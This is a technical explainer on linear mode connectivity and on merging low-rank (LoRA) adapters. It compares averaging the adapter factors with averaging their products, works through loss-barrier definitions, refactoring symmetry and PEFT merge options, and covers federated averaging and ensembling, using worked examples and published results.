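# Linear mode connectivity between independently fine-tuned low-rank adapters, and when merging them works

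## Low-rank adapters, loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

Fine-tuning is further training that improves a model, already trained on a large, general body of data, at a narrower task. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), uses fewer computing resources to do this by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged and learning a small update to add to them. Many adapters now exist for the same popular base models. Whether two of them can be combined by simple arithmetic, such as averaging, depends on the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) at the weights between the two trained models. In the favourable case, called linear mode connectivity, the loss does not rise along the straight line from one model's weights to the other's.

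The idea is older than LoRA, and most of the early evidence comes from whole networks trained from scratch. Such networks have much less in common than two adapters do, so this evidence should be applied to adapters with some care.

### The low-rank update

Most parameters of a large language model sit in weight matrices, each of which turns a vector of inputs into a vector of outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the pretrained matrix W₀ and to write the adapted matrix as

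W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + sBA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W₀. A maps the layer's input to r numbers, which B then maps to the output space. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and it limits how many independent directions the update can change. Hu and colleagues set the constant scale s to α/r, with α fixed in advance, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

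Training starts with random Gaussian numbers in A and zeros in B. The product is then zero, and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. This start has a less obvious consequence. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The gradient for B is sGAᵀ, and the gradient for A is sBᵀG, which vanishes as long as B is zero. The first step therefore moves only B, and after one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η the update is

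ΔW = −ηs²GAᵀA,

where full fine-tuning would have given −ηG. The factor AᵀA keeps only what lies along the r input directions that A happened to draw. Two adapters with different random A's thus begin learning in different slices of the input space, even if they see identical data.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a square matrix of width 4096 and an adapter of rank 8. The full matrix has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. The adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the matrix. The saving in training memory matters as much as the saving in storage, because the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 on two matrices per layer, the file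 stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA lost little accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a RoBERTa-base model with 0.3 million adapter parameters averaged 87.2, against a previously published 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the de facto standard for fine-tuning large models efficiently. It also notes that the original method adapted only the query and value matrices of the attention module, while later users choose which matrices to adapt. Two adapters for the same base model may therefore change different matrices.

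After training, a user can add sBA into W₀ once and run the result without extra computation, or subtract it again and add another adapter's update. An adapted model therefore has ordinary weights, and one can draw a straight line from it to any other model of the same shape. However, interpolating between two adapters' factors, B and A, follows a different path from interpolating between their products, BA.

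### The loss surface and the height of a barrier

Write θ for the list of all a model's weights. For a model with seven billion of them, θ is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, and the loss L(θ) gives each point a height. This is the loss surface, and training is a walk downhill on it. Given two trained models θ₁ and θ₂, the straight path between them is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1.

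At λ = ½, the path passes through the plain average of the two sets of weights. The interpolation curve plots the loss against λ. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the loss may not stay low along the path, even when both endpoints are good.

The loss barrier measures how far the curve rises, and the literature contains two definitions of it. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take the highest point on the path and subtract the mean of the two endpoints:

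mean-based barrier = max L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)].

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, instead join the two endpoint losses by a straight line and look for the largest excess over that line:

line-based barrier = max { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] }.

With equal endpoints the two agree. With unequal ones they can differ a good deal, as in this made-up case, where one model has a loss of 1.00 and the other 2.00:

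| λ | Loss on the path | Line joining the endpoint losses | Excess over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The highest loss on the path is 2.00 and the mean of the endpoint losses is 1.50, so the mean-based barrier is 0.50. The line-based barrier is 0.10. Both are positive even though no point on the path has a higher loss than the worse endpoint. The mean-based barrier is always at least half the gap between the endpoint losses, because the worse endpoint is on the path. Entezari and colleagues chose the line-based definition because it assigns no barrier to a loss that changes linearly from one model to the other.

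The choice of baseline hardly matters for two adapters trained on the same task, because their endpoint losses are usually close, but it matters a lot for adapters trained on different tasks. If one adapter has a loss of 0.4 on its own task and the other has a loss of 2.4 on that same task, the mean-based barrier is at least 1.0, however smooth the path.

Two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier on the straight path between them is close to zero, though the threshold for "close" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues measure classification error at 30 points on the line and accept a rise of less than two percentage points. Entezari and colleagues mostly measure only the midpoint, after finding in their experiments that this came within 0.0001 of the true maximum. Measuring only the midpoint suits networks trained by the same recipe, but it is riskier for an uneven pair because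 the highest point may be elsewhere on the path.

### From curved paths to straight ones

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues reported that a bent path of low loss can connect separately trained image classifiers, although the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. Researchers had long pictured the minima of a neural network's loss as isolated valleys. Crisostomi (2026) recounts in *Model Merging* that Garipov's group found two straight segments with a well-chosen corner were often enough, while Draxler's group searched for the lowest-loss path and found that the loss was nearly constant along it.

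Some of that early evidence has not held up. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found a bug in the Garipov group's training script that limited the method to models already near each other. They also ran the Draxler group's program four times and got peak training losses between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and about 2.3 for an untrained one. Their own method, which moves one layer at a time and retrains a little after each move, consistently found low-loss curved paths across a wide range of image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to an image generator and to a model that matches images with captions. The 2018 conclusion therefore still holds, with better evidence than it originally had. But a curved path is of little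 use for averaging, because the average of two models lies on the straight line between them.

Frankle and colleagues named linear mode connectivity and were the first to study it systematically. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different order of examples and different random distortions of the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. With k = 0, when the copies shared only their random starting weights, the error along the line rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. This barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet. Because copies made later also had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the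 CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length training run from step k onward, and the result did not change. Something early in training therefore determines which low-loss region the network ends in.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) showed in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that pretraining, which is a very long shared phase, has the same effect. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, but they did find one between two networks trained on the target data from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. They concluded that the fine-tuned copies stay in one basin, which is roughly a region where the loss is low and stays low along straight lines between solutions.

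The distance between two networks does not by itself explain whether a barrier separates them, though it fits the results on most of their datasets. On the photographs, the distance was 193 between two fine-tuned copies and 815 between two networks trained from scratch. On the chest X-rays, however, the distances were 200 and 255, and there was still a barrier between the networks trained from scratch. The two pairs differed far more in how similar their internal features were. In one of the middle layers for the X-ray task, a standard similarity score was 0.61 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.0004 for the pair trained from scratch.

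### Why networks trained from scratch need realigning

Much of the trouble with averaging networks trained from scratch comes from the arbitrary order of their neurons. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the neurons have input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), the network computes x. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1), and the network still computes x. But if we average the two networks, every weight is zero, so the result outputs 0 for every x.

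Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer generally leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer's inputs are reordered to match. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, and nothing makes two training runs from different random starts arrive at the same one.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order account for nearly all the barriers, so that in wide enough networks, most solutions found by ordinary training could be connected by a straight line without a barrier once their neurons were suitably reordered. They proved this only for a network with one hidden layer at random initialization, and supported the broader claim with experiments on more than 3,000 trained networks. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, gave practical methods for finding the reordering and joined large ResNets with no barrier after seconds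 to minutes of computation. The methods worked less well on narrow networks, which led Ainsworth and colleagues to suspect that reordering is only part of the explanation.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out a further limit, which is that the evidence mostly supports aligning networks pair by pair. This is a weaker property than having one reordering of each network that suits all the others at once. Crisostomi gives the example of mapping network A onto B, then onto C, then back onto A with separately computed reorderings, which produces different weights from the original A, in a different basin. His remedy computes all the reorderings jointly, through a common reference space.

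Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow other changes to their weights besides reordering neurons that leave their outputs the same. These include rotating the vectors that pass between layers, permuting attention heads, and multiplying one matrix inside a head by an invertible matrix and its partner by the inverse. (An adapter's B and A allow a change of this last kind.) Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use all of these. They first match the two models' weights by similarity, then adjust the continuous transformations of both models by gradient descent to lower the loss on the line between them. Matching alone barely changed the barrier for language models. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia pair, the barrier went from 4.60 to 4.75 with matching alone and fell to 0.23 with the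 full procedure. The full procedure also lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 at 6.9 billion parameters, and from 8.10 to 1.53 for a pair of seven-billion-parameter OLMo models. These are mean-based barriers in the logarithm of perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The small figures may well understate the barriers, because the procedure tunes its transformations on WikiText's own training text, which could favour the mixtures over the endpoints. For the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, perplexity starts at 13.2, drops to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and climbs to 15.7 in the middle. Measured from that dip, the barrier is 0.48 rather than 0.18. Performance also suffers on other tasks, such as the science questions of SciQ, where the original one-billion-parameter model scored 83.9%, the unaligned mixture 35.5% and the aligned one 64.4%. By 2026, alignment has been applied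 to models of practical size and recovers much of the performance lost to naive averaging, but not yet enough for the merged model to replace either parent.

### What "independently trained" can mean

Tian and colleagues complain that writers use "independent" for quite different situations. For example, one of the best-known pairs in the 2018 work, two ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, consists of fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained network. Tian and colleagues count networks as independent only if they start from different random weights and train to the end without later realignment. Two adapters for the same base model cannot qualify, because they branch from a common checkpoint, much as Frankle's copies do, with all of pretraining as the shared phase.

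Within that common ancestry there are still several degrees of separation:

| What differs | What it means for two adapters | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | The same examples arrive in a different sequence | Data, task, starting A, all settings |
| Random start | A begins from a different random draw, usually with a new data order as well | Data, task, all settings |
| Data for one task | Each adapter sees its own examples, such as two halves of a dataset | Task and settings |
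| Task | One adapter learns, say, translation and the other arithmetic | Often the settings |
| Trainer | Strangers choose the data, task, rank, scale, target layers and learning rate | The base model |

Results for one row do not necessarily hold for the rows below it. Frankle and colleagues credit the earliest known example of a straight low-loss path to Nagarajan and Kolter in 2019, who trained small networks from one random start on separate parts of a set of handwritten digits. The data differed, but the task was the same and very easy. Neyshabur's fine-tuned pairs also shared a task. Neither result establishes whether a translation adapter and an arithmetic adapter have a usable midpoint, and for such a pair, the loss has to be checked on both tasks.

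Two adapters for the same base model always share exactly the same base weights W₀, the architecture and every layer that neither adapter changes. Both updates also start from zero. The adapters may differ in their randomly initialized A matrices, ranks, scales, target layers and any new output layer added for classification.

The shared, frozen W₀ in effect fixes the order of the neurons, so both adapters learn their updates for the same ordering. Reordering a layer's outputs with a permutation P turns W₀ + sBA into PW₀ + sPBA, and PW₀ is generally not the base the other adapter was trained on. Averaging two adapters' updates also keeps W₀ intact and only halves each update, whereas averaging two networks trained from scratch blends two unrelated numbers in every weight.

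## Averaging the adapter factors and averaging their products

A full model is a single list of weights, so only one straight line connects two models. An adapter consists of two matrices, and a user can average two adapters before or after multiplying each adapter's matrices together. The results generally differ. Averaging before multiplying follows a straight line through the space of factors, while averaging after multiplying follows one through the space of weights, and there can be a loss barrier on one line but not the other.

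Suppose that two adapters for the same base have the same rank and the same scale s, which the formulas below leave out. Let λ be the weight on the first adapter. Factor averaging gives the update

F(λ) = (λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)(λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂),

and product averaging gives

P(λ) = λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂.

Adding P(λ) to the base weights gives exactly the straight line between the two adapted models. Papers also call factor averaging "linear fusion" or "direct merging". Other names for product averaging include "multiplied merging" and "linear ensemble", though the method does not average the two models' predictions.

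### The correction term

Multiplying out the factor average gives four terms:

F(λ) = λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives this expansion as its reason for merging products. Each adapter's own product is weighted by λ² or (1 − λ)² instead of the λ or 1 − λ the user presumably wanted. The other two terms pair one adapter's A with the other's B, and neither training run optimized such a pairing.

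Because λ² = λ − λ(1 − λ) and (1 − λ)² = (1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ), the terms regroup into

F(λ) = P(λ) − λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The correction vanishes at both endpoints. Its coefficient λ(1 − λ) peaks at λ = 0.5, where it equals 0.25; at λ = 0.1 it is 0.09. The even average, which is the one people most often want, is therefore where the two updates lie furthest apart. Seen in the space of weights, the factor path is a parabola that leaves the straight line at one adapter and rejoins it at the other. (The largest gap in weights need not produce the largest gap in loss.)

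The two averages agree at every λ if the adapters have equal A's or equal B's. They also agree whenever the product of the two differences is zero, for example if the B's differ only in their first column and the A's only in their second row. Equal A's matter most in practice because some training methods freeze A at a shared random value and train only B.

A similar formula holds for any number of adapters with weights wᵢ that sum to one. If B̄ and Ā are the weighted averages of the factors, the product average exceeds the factor average by

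Σ wᵢ(Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā).

This has the form of a covariance. Factor averaging goes wrong to the extent that the adapters' B's and A's vary together.

### Refactoring symmetry

The frozen base fixes the order of the neurons for both adapters, which spares them the realignment that networks trained from scratch need. But the r numbers that pass from A to B are internal to each adapter, and nothing outside it fixes their order, sign or size. For any invertible r × r matrix Q,

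(BQ)(Q⁻¹A) = BA.

Infinitely many pairs of factors therefore give the same model. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, call such pairs gauge-equivalent and require a merging rule to return the same result whichever equivalent pair it receives. Product averaging meets this requirement because it uses the factors only through BA, whereas the result of factor averaging can change with the choice of pair.

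A rank-one adapter is enough to show this. Let B be a single column b and A a single row a, and let a second adapter have the factors −b and −a. Both signs cancel in the product, so the two adapters compute the same function. Product averaging returns ba for every λ. Factor averaging returns

((2λ − 1)b)((2λ − 1)a) = (2λ − 1)²ba.

At λ = 0.25 only a quarter of the update is left, and at λ = 0.5 none is, so the merged model is the pretrained one. A plot of the loss along this path would show a barrier between two identical models, with the loss returning to its pretrained value at the midpoint.

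Rescaling the factors also makes their average inaccurate. If the second adapter has the factors 4b and a/4, its product is still ba, but averaging the factors with equal weights gives (2.5b)(0.625a) = 1.5625ba, which is 56% too large.

Ordinary training can produce the sign-flipped copy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that if an adapter's inner dimensions are reordered or their signs are flipped, the Adam optimizer's steps are reordered or flipped in the same way. If one run starts from a random A and another from −A, with the same data in the same order, the two runs learn the same update at every step and finish with opposite factors. A Gaussian draw is as likely to give −A as A. At rank 8, there are 2⁸ × 8! = 10,321,920 versions of A that differ only in the order and signs of the inner dimensions, all of them equally likely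 as starting points and all leading to the same trained model.

### Two adapters on orthogonal directions

Two independent draws of A are almost never similar. In a layer with 4096 inputs, the cosine between two random rows is typically about 1/64, so the rows are almost perpendicular. Training may not change this much. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an image-texture experiment, run at a learning rate of 0.0001, in which the adapter weights ended at a distance of 0.45 from their starting point, while two random starting points were 1.155 apart.

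An example with perpendicular factors is therefore closer to the usual situation. Let the first adapter read the first of two input coordinates and write to the first output coordinate, and let the second adapter do the same with the second coordinates. At λ = 0.5 the merged adapters behave as follows:

| Input | First adapter adds | Second adapter adds | Product average adds | Factor average adds |
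|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Averaging the products keeps half of each adapter's update. Averaging the factors keeps only a quarter of each and adds two cross terms of the same size, which map the first adapter's input to the second adapter's output and vice versa. As a result, the factor-averaged adapter responds to both inputs in the same way.

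The difference grows with the number of adapters. With N adapters at equal weights, product averaging keeps 1/N of each update, while factor averaging keeps 1/N² and adds N(N − 1) cross terms. For seven adapters, the fractions are about 14% and 2%, and there are 42 cross terms.

A common remedy for the shrinkage is to weight the factors by square roots. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) does this to merge an adapter trained on the language of well-drilling reports with one trained to answer questions. It multiplies both factors of one adapter by √λ and both factors of the other by √(1 − λ). The adapters' own products then get the intended weights λ and 1 − λ, but each cross term gets √(λ(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.1, each cross term has a weight of 0.3, three times that of the less-weighted adapter's own product. Square-root weights also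 make the merged update too large when the adapters are alike. Merging two identical adapters evenly gives twice the original update.

### Rank, concatenation and compression

A clear advantage of factor averaging is that the merged adapter has the same shape as the originals, so its rank is at most r however many adapters are merged. Averaging the products of N adapters can give a matrix of rank Nr.

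This growth in rank matters only to users who want to keep the result as a separate adapter, because anyone who wants a single merged model can add a product average of any rank to W₀.

Concatenation stores the product average exactly. It places the weighted B's side by side and stacks the A's on top of each other, so that

[λB₁, (1 − λ)B₂] × [A₁ stacked on A₂] = λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂.

Concatenation produces no cross terms because each block of the wide B multiplies only the corresponding block of the tall A. It also works for adapters of different ranks, whose factors cannot be averaged directly because their shapes differ. Two rank-8 adapters for a 4096 × 4096 matrix become one rank-16 adapter, which has less than 1% as many parameters as the full matrix.

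Writers use "concatenation" for both the sum of the updates and their average. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tests both versions. The plain version gives the sum, and the scaled version divides every factor by √N, for N adapters, to give the average. This scaling can greatly affect results. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) merged adapters that each held the contents of one document, then asked the merged model questions about all the documents. With ten adapters, the answers' word overlap with the correct ones scored 0.6 out of 100 using the sum and 18.6 using the average.

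A user can reduce the product average back to rank r with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes a matrix as a sum of mutually perpendicular rank-one pieces, whose sizes are the singular values. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest rank-r matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This squared error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The user then splits each remaining singular value evenly between the new B and the new A by scaling the corresponding vector in each by its square root.

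The computation takes little time or memory because it never forms the full matrix. *MORE* (2026), a method for combining large pools of adapters, decomposes the two concatenated factors separately, multiplies the inner parts into a small core matrix, and then decomposes the core. For two rank-8 adapters, the core is 16 × 16 and has the same nonzero singular values as the full 4096 × 4096 update.

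Compression can still lose important information. In the orthogonal example, the product average has two singular values of 0.5, so cutting it to rank one discards half of its squared size. One of the best rank-one approximations keeps the first adapter's half and drops the second's. The factor average is another, so for this pair the SVD gets no closer to the product average than factor averaging does. If the second adapter's update were three times larger, the SVD would keep it and drop the first, even if the smaller update mattered just as much for its task.

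Real adapters usually have singular values of different sizes, and their directions may overlap, so truncating the SVD can lose much less, depending on the pair. The discarded singular values measure the error in the weights, but not the resulting change in accuracy. *MORE* partly compensates for the loss by multiplying each compressed layer by one number, chosen on sample inputs to restore the strength of the original adapters, but this cannot recover a direction that the SVD has dropped.

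For two rank-r adapters at equal weights, the options compare as follows:

| Operation | Weight on each adapter's own product | Weight on each cross term | Rank | Changes if an adapter is refactored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | at most r | yes |
| Factor averaging with square-root weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | at most r | yes |
| Concatenation, scaled to the average | 0.5 | 0 | at most 2r | no |
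| Truncated SVD of the product average | 0.5, before truncation | 0, before truncation | at most r | no |

### What common software computes

Many users merge adapters with Hugging Face's PEFT library, whose option names are easy to misread. Li and colleagues checked its source code as of September 30, 2026. The "linear" option multiplies both factors of each adapter by the square root of the product of the adapter's weight and scale, then sums the B's and the A's separately, so the product of the sums contains cross terms. The "cat" option concatenates the factors, which gives the exact weighted sum of the updates.

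PEFT also offers several rules that delete some entries before merging, such as TIES, which trims small entries and resolves sign conflicts, and DARE, which drops entries at random. These rules act on the full updates in variants whose names end in "_svd", and on the factors otherwise. Merging adapters "with TIES" can therefore mean either procedure.

Negative weights, which some users try in order to subtract a skill, can also have the wrong effect. LoraHub, which searches for good weights for a set of existing adapters, computes the merged update as (Σ wᵢBᵢ)(Σ wᵢAᵢ). A weight of −1 multiplies both of an adapter's factors by −1, so the signs cancel and the adapter's own product is added instead of subtracted. PEFT avoids this by applying the minus sign only to A.

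Li and colleagues recommend either combining the adapters' products or first rewriting the adapters so that they share a factor. Putting each adapter into a standard form separately is not enough. If each is written using its SVD, the signs of both vectors in each rank-one piece can still be flipped together. A rank-8 adapter therefore has 256 possible versions, and the cross terms differ between them.

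*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives the adapters a shared factor by placing all their updates side by side and applying one SVD to the combined matrix. Each update then equals the shared left-hand matrix times its own right-hand matrix. Averaging the right-hand matrices reproduces the product average exactly, but the decomposition is useful for rules such as TIES, which compare adapters entry by entry and need the entries to correspond.

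### How much the choice matters in practice

*LoRA Merging with SVD*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, tests this distinction. It reports that the cross terms of factor averaging degrade performance, that product averaging shows linear mode connectivity, and that compressing the product average with an SVD preserves its performance at the original storage size. The paper calls product averaging "optimal" based on the connectivity result, which goes too far because a path without a barrier can still have a midpoint that is worse than another way of merging the adapters. The compression result is encouraging, but it cannot hold for every pair, as the orthogonal example shows.

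Zhuang and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. They compare mergers of adapters for seven language-understanding tasks, and test them on those tasks and two others. For ordinary adapters they took the scores from an earlier paper on a merging method called LoRA-LEGO. They then trained adapters with their own method, CoTo, which switches off the adapter in randomly chosen layers early in training. The average accuracies over the nine tasks, in percent, were:

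| Base model | Adapters | Factor averaging | Product averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Ordinary | 47.17 | 56.84 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | CoTo | 58.53 | 56.66 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Ordinary | 49.86 | 69.35 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | CoTo | 66.84 | 67.05 |

For ordinary adapters, product averaging scores 10 points higher than factor averaging on the 7B model and 19 points higher on the 13B model. It does better on eight of the nine tasks at 7B and on all nine at 13B. On the seven training tasks at 13B, unmerged adapters score 81.8% on average, compared with 72.8% for product averaging and 51.9% for factor averaging. Merging therefore lowers the average score by about 9 points with product averaging and about 30 with factor averaging.

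These results do not show how much of the damage comes from the cross terms and how much from shrinkage. If all seven adapters had equal weights, factor averaging would leave only 2% of each update, and a merged model that close to its base would do badly even without cross terms. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) offers some evidence that shrinkage is not the whole explanation. Its version of factor merging sums the factors and multiplies the result by an overall coefficient, which can make up for the lost size. Merging the factors separately still typically lowered average performance by more than 10% compared with merging the products. The paper attributes this drop to the cross terms, which seems likely if the coefficient was well chosen.

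With CoTo, the gap almost disappears at 13B and reverses at 7B. Almost all of the change comes from factor averaging, which gains 11 points at 7B and 17 at 13B, while product averaging stays level at 7B and drops by 2 points at 13B. The advantage of product averaging therefore depends on how the adapters were trained. One possible reason is that CoTo leaves the factors of different adapters closer together, which would make the correction term smaller. The two operations still produce different models. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, the 7B factor average scored 61.75% and the product average 47.75%, although their overall scores were similar. The gains from CoTo are also a little uncertain, since the baseline scores come from another group's experiments.

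Yang and colleagues' document adapters allow another check on the algebra. Their adapters come from two hypernetworks, which are networks that read a document and output an adapter for it. One, called SHINE, produces adapters that point in very similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89 between updates. For the other, Doc-to-LoRA, the average cosine is 0.14. If similar updates from one generator also have similar factors, the correction term should matter less for SHINE. For pairs of documents, this is what the scores show:

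| Source of the adapters | Average cosine | Factor averaging | Product averaging with SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.14 | 41.2 | 48.5 |
| SHINE | 0.89 | 44.7 | 44.6 |

Every method gets much worse with more documents, and the gap for Doc-to-LoRA narrows to about 2 points with five documents and less than 1 with ten, both within the margin of error. Adapters trained in the ordinary way on the same passages had average cosines between 0.001 and 0.025, so one might expect the choice between averaging factors and averaging products to matter at least as much for them, but Yang and colleagues did not merge those adapters.

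Their uncompressed product average for pairs of Doc-to-LoRA adapters scored 24.1, half as much as its compressed version. This is hard to explain, because compression only removes the smaller components. Those components may have been harmful, or the rank-16 adapter may have been scaled differently from the rank-8 one. For SHINE, the two versions scored almost the same, 44.3 and 44.6, as one would expect. The low score for Doc-to-LoRA is therefore weak evidence against exact averaging.

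Some developers already average updates when they build large models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of an image generator separately, with different reward settings, and averaged their "LoRA deltas". Their version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points above the original on a public leaderboard, but most of their recipe concerns the rewards, and the score does not isolate the effect of averaging.

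### Federated training and identical starting factors

In federated training, many participants, called clients, improve one model without sharing their data. Each round, a server sends every client the same adapter. The clients train it on their own data and send back the trained factors, which the server combines into the adapter for the next round. The simplest method averages the B's and the A's separately.

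Since all clients start from the same factors, one might expect the correction term to vanish. It does not, because it depends on where the clients finish. Suppose that two clients receive B and A and change them by bᵢ and aᵢ. The common starting point cancels from the differences, and with equal weights the factor average differs from the product average by

−¼(b₁ − b₂)(a₁ − a₂).

For example, let both factors be the single number 1. One client raises both to 1.2 and the other lowers both to 0.8. Their products are 1.44 and 0.64, which average 1.04, but the averaged factors multiply to 1. The error of 0.04 is small because it is the product of two small changes. It grows with longer rounds, higher learning rates and more varied data, and can recur in every round.

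In Zhuang and colleagues' texture experiment, two ordinary adapters trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 finished 0.07 apart when they started from almost the same factors, and 1.81 apart when they started independently. At 0.001 the distances were 1.71 and 3.12, so the higher learning rate undid much of the benefit of a common start. Both runs used the same task, and federated clients with different data could well drift further.

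Chen and colleagues consider refactoring the more basic problem with averaging factors here, because a rule that depends on arbitrary factors has no well-defined answer to check for accuracy. Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that federated clients do share a starting pair, and that the error would remain even if everyone agreed on one way to write the factors. Their account fits the standard procedure better, because the server chooses the factors and no client has a reason to rewrite them before sending them back. Refactoring is a much more serious problem for adapters from unrelated training runs.

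The simplest fix is to freeze A, so that clients train and send only B. The correction term is then exactly zero, and the server can average the adapters without increasing their rank. However, the adapter is limited to the r input directions set by A's random initialization.

Chen and colleagues' method, GLoRA, keeps both factors trainable. The server finds the output directions that each client's B spans, which are the same however the client factors its update. It then finds the R directions that the clients have most in common, projects every update onto them, and averages the results. The average is exact if R is large enough to cover all the clients' directions. If R is too small, the server loses the parts of the updates that lie outside the R directions. R never needs to exceed the sum of the clients' ranks, but an exact average may require that much, which is the rank concatenation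 uses.

The choice of factors matters again when clients have different ranks. In the usual scheme, the server averages the products, splits the result with an SVD, and sends each client as many leading components as its rank allows. The SVD can flip signs or swap components of nearly equal size from one round to the next, so a low-rank client may receive a different part of the adapter. *Align Before Aggregation* (Qiao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the input directions of eight clients matched the server's during training of LLaMA-2-7B. After ten rounds, the typical match was well below perfect even with equal ranks, and it was worse when the ranks were more varied.

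Qiao and colleagues' method replaces each client's input directions with the server's. They point out that only rotating a client's factors into alignment would leave the product BA, and therefore the average, unchanged. Replacing the directions makes the components consistent from round to round, but it also changes the update that the client learned, and the possible error is larger when the match is worse.

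## Merging weights compared with ensembling predictions

Factor averaging and product averaging both produce a single model. Prediction ensembling instead keeps the adapted models separate, runs each on the same input and averages their predictions. Ensembling is much older than adapters and often improves accuracy, because separately trained models make partly different mistakes. But it requires a full run of every model. Merging is appealing partly because one averaged model might behave like the ensemble with a fraction of the compute, and under some conditions it does.

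### One layer and many layers

Within a single layer, averaging the adapters' products and averaging their outputs are the same operation. If the layer receives the input h, then

(W₀ + λsB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)sB₂A₂)h = W₀h + λsB₁A₁h + (1 − λ)sB₂A₂h.

The left side merges the updates and then applies them. The right side runs each adapter on h and averages the results. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines merging in the second form, as a weighted sum of the vectors that the adapters add to a layer's output.

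Software can therefore use whichever form is more convenient. Folding the updates into W₀ adds no computation, while keeping the adapters separate lets the user change the weights for each request. Running five separate rank-8 adapters beside a 4096 × 4096 matrix adds only about 2% to the number of multiplications.

The two sides are equal only if both adapters receive the same h. In an ensemble, they do in the first adapted layer but generally not in later ones, because each model's later layers take their input from that model's own earlier layers. In a merged model, every layer after the first adapted one takes input that already blends the effects of both adapters.

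Merging weights can give a worse result than ensembling predictions even in a network of two layers that each multiply by a single number. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x, let both base weights be 1, and let two adapters change (w₁, w₂) to (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Both adapted models return x, so their average prediction is also x. The averaged weights are (1.25, 1.25), so the merged model returns 1.5625x. If x is the correct answer, both models and the ensemble have no error, while the merged model has a squared error of about 0.32x². There is therefore a loss barrier between the two models, even though the network has no nonlinear activations.

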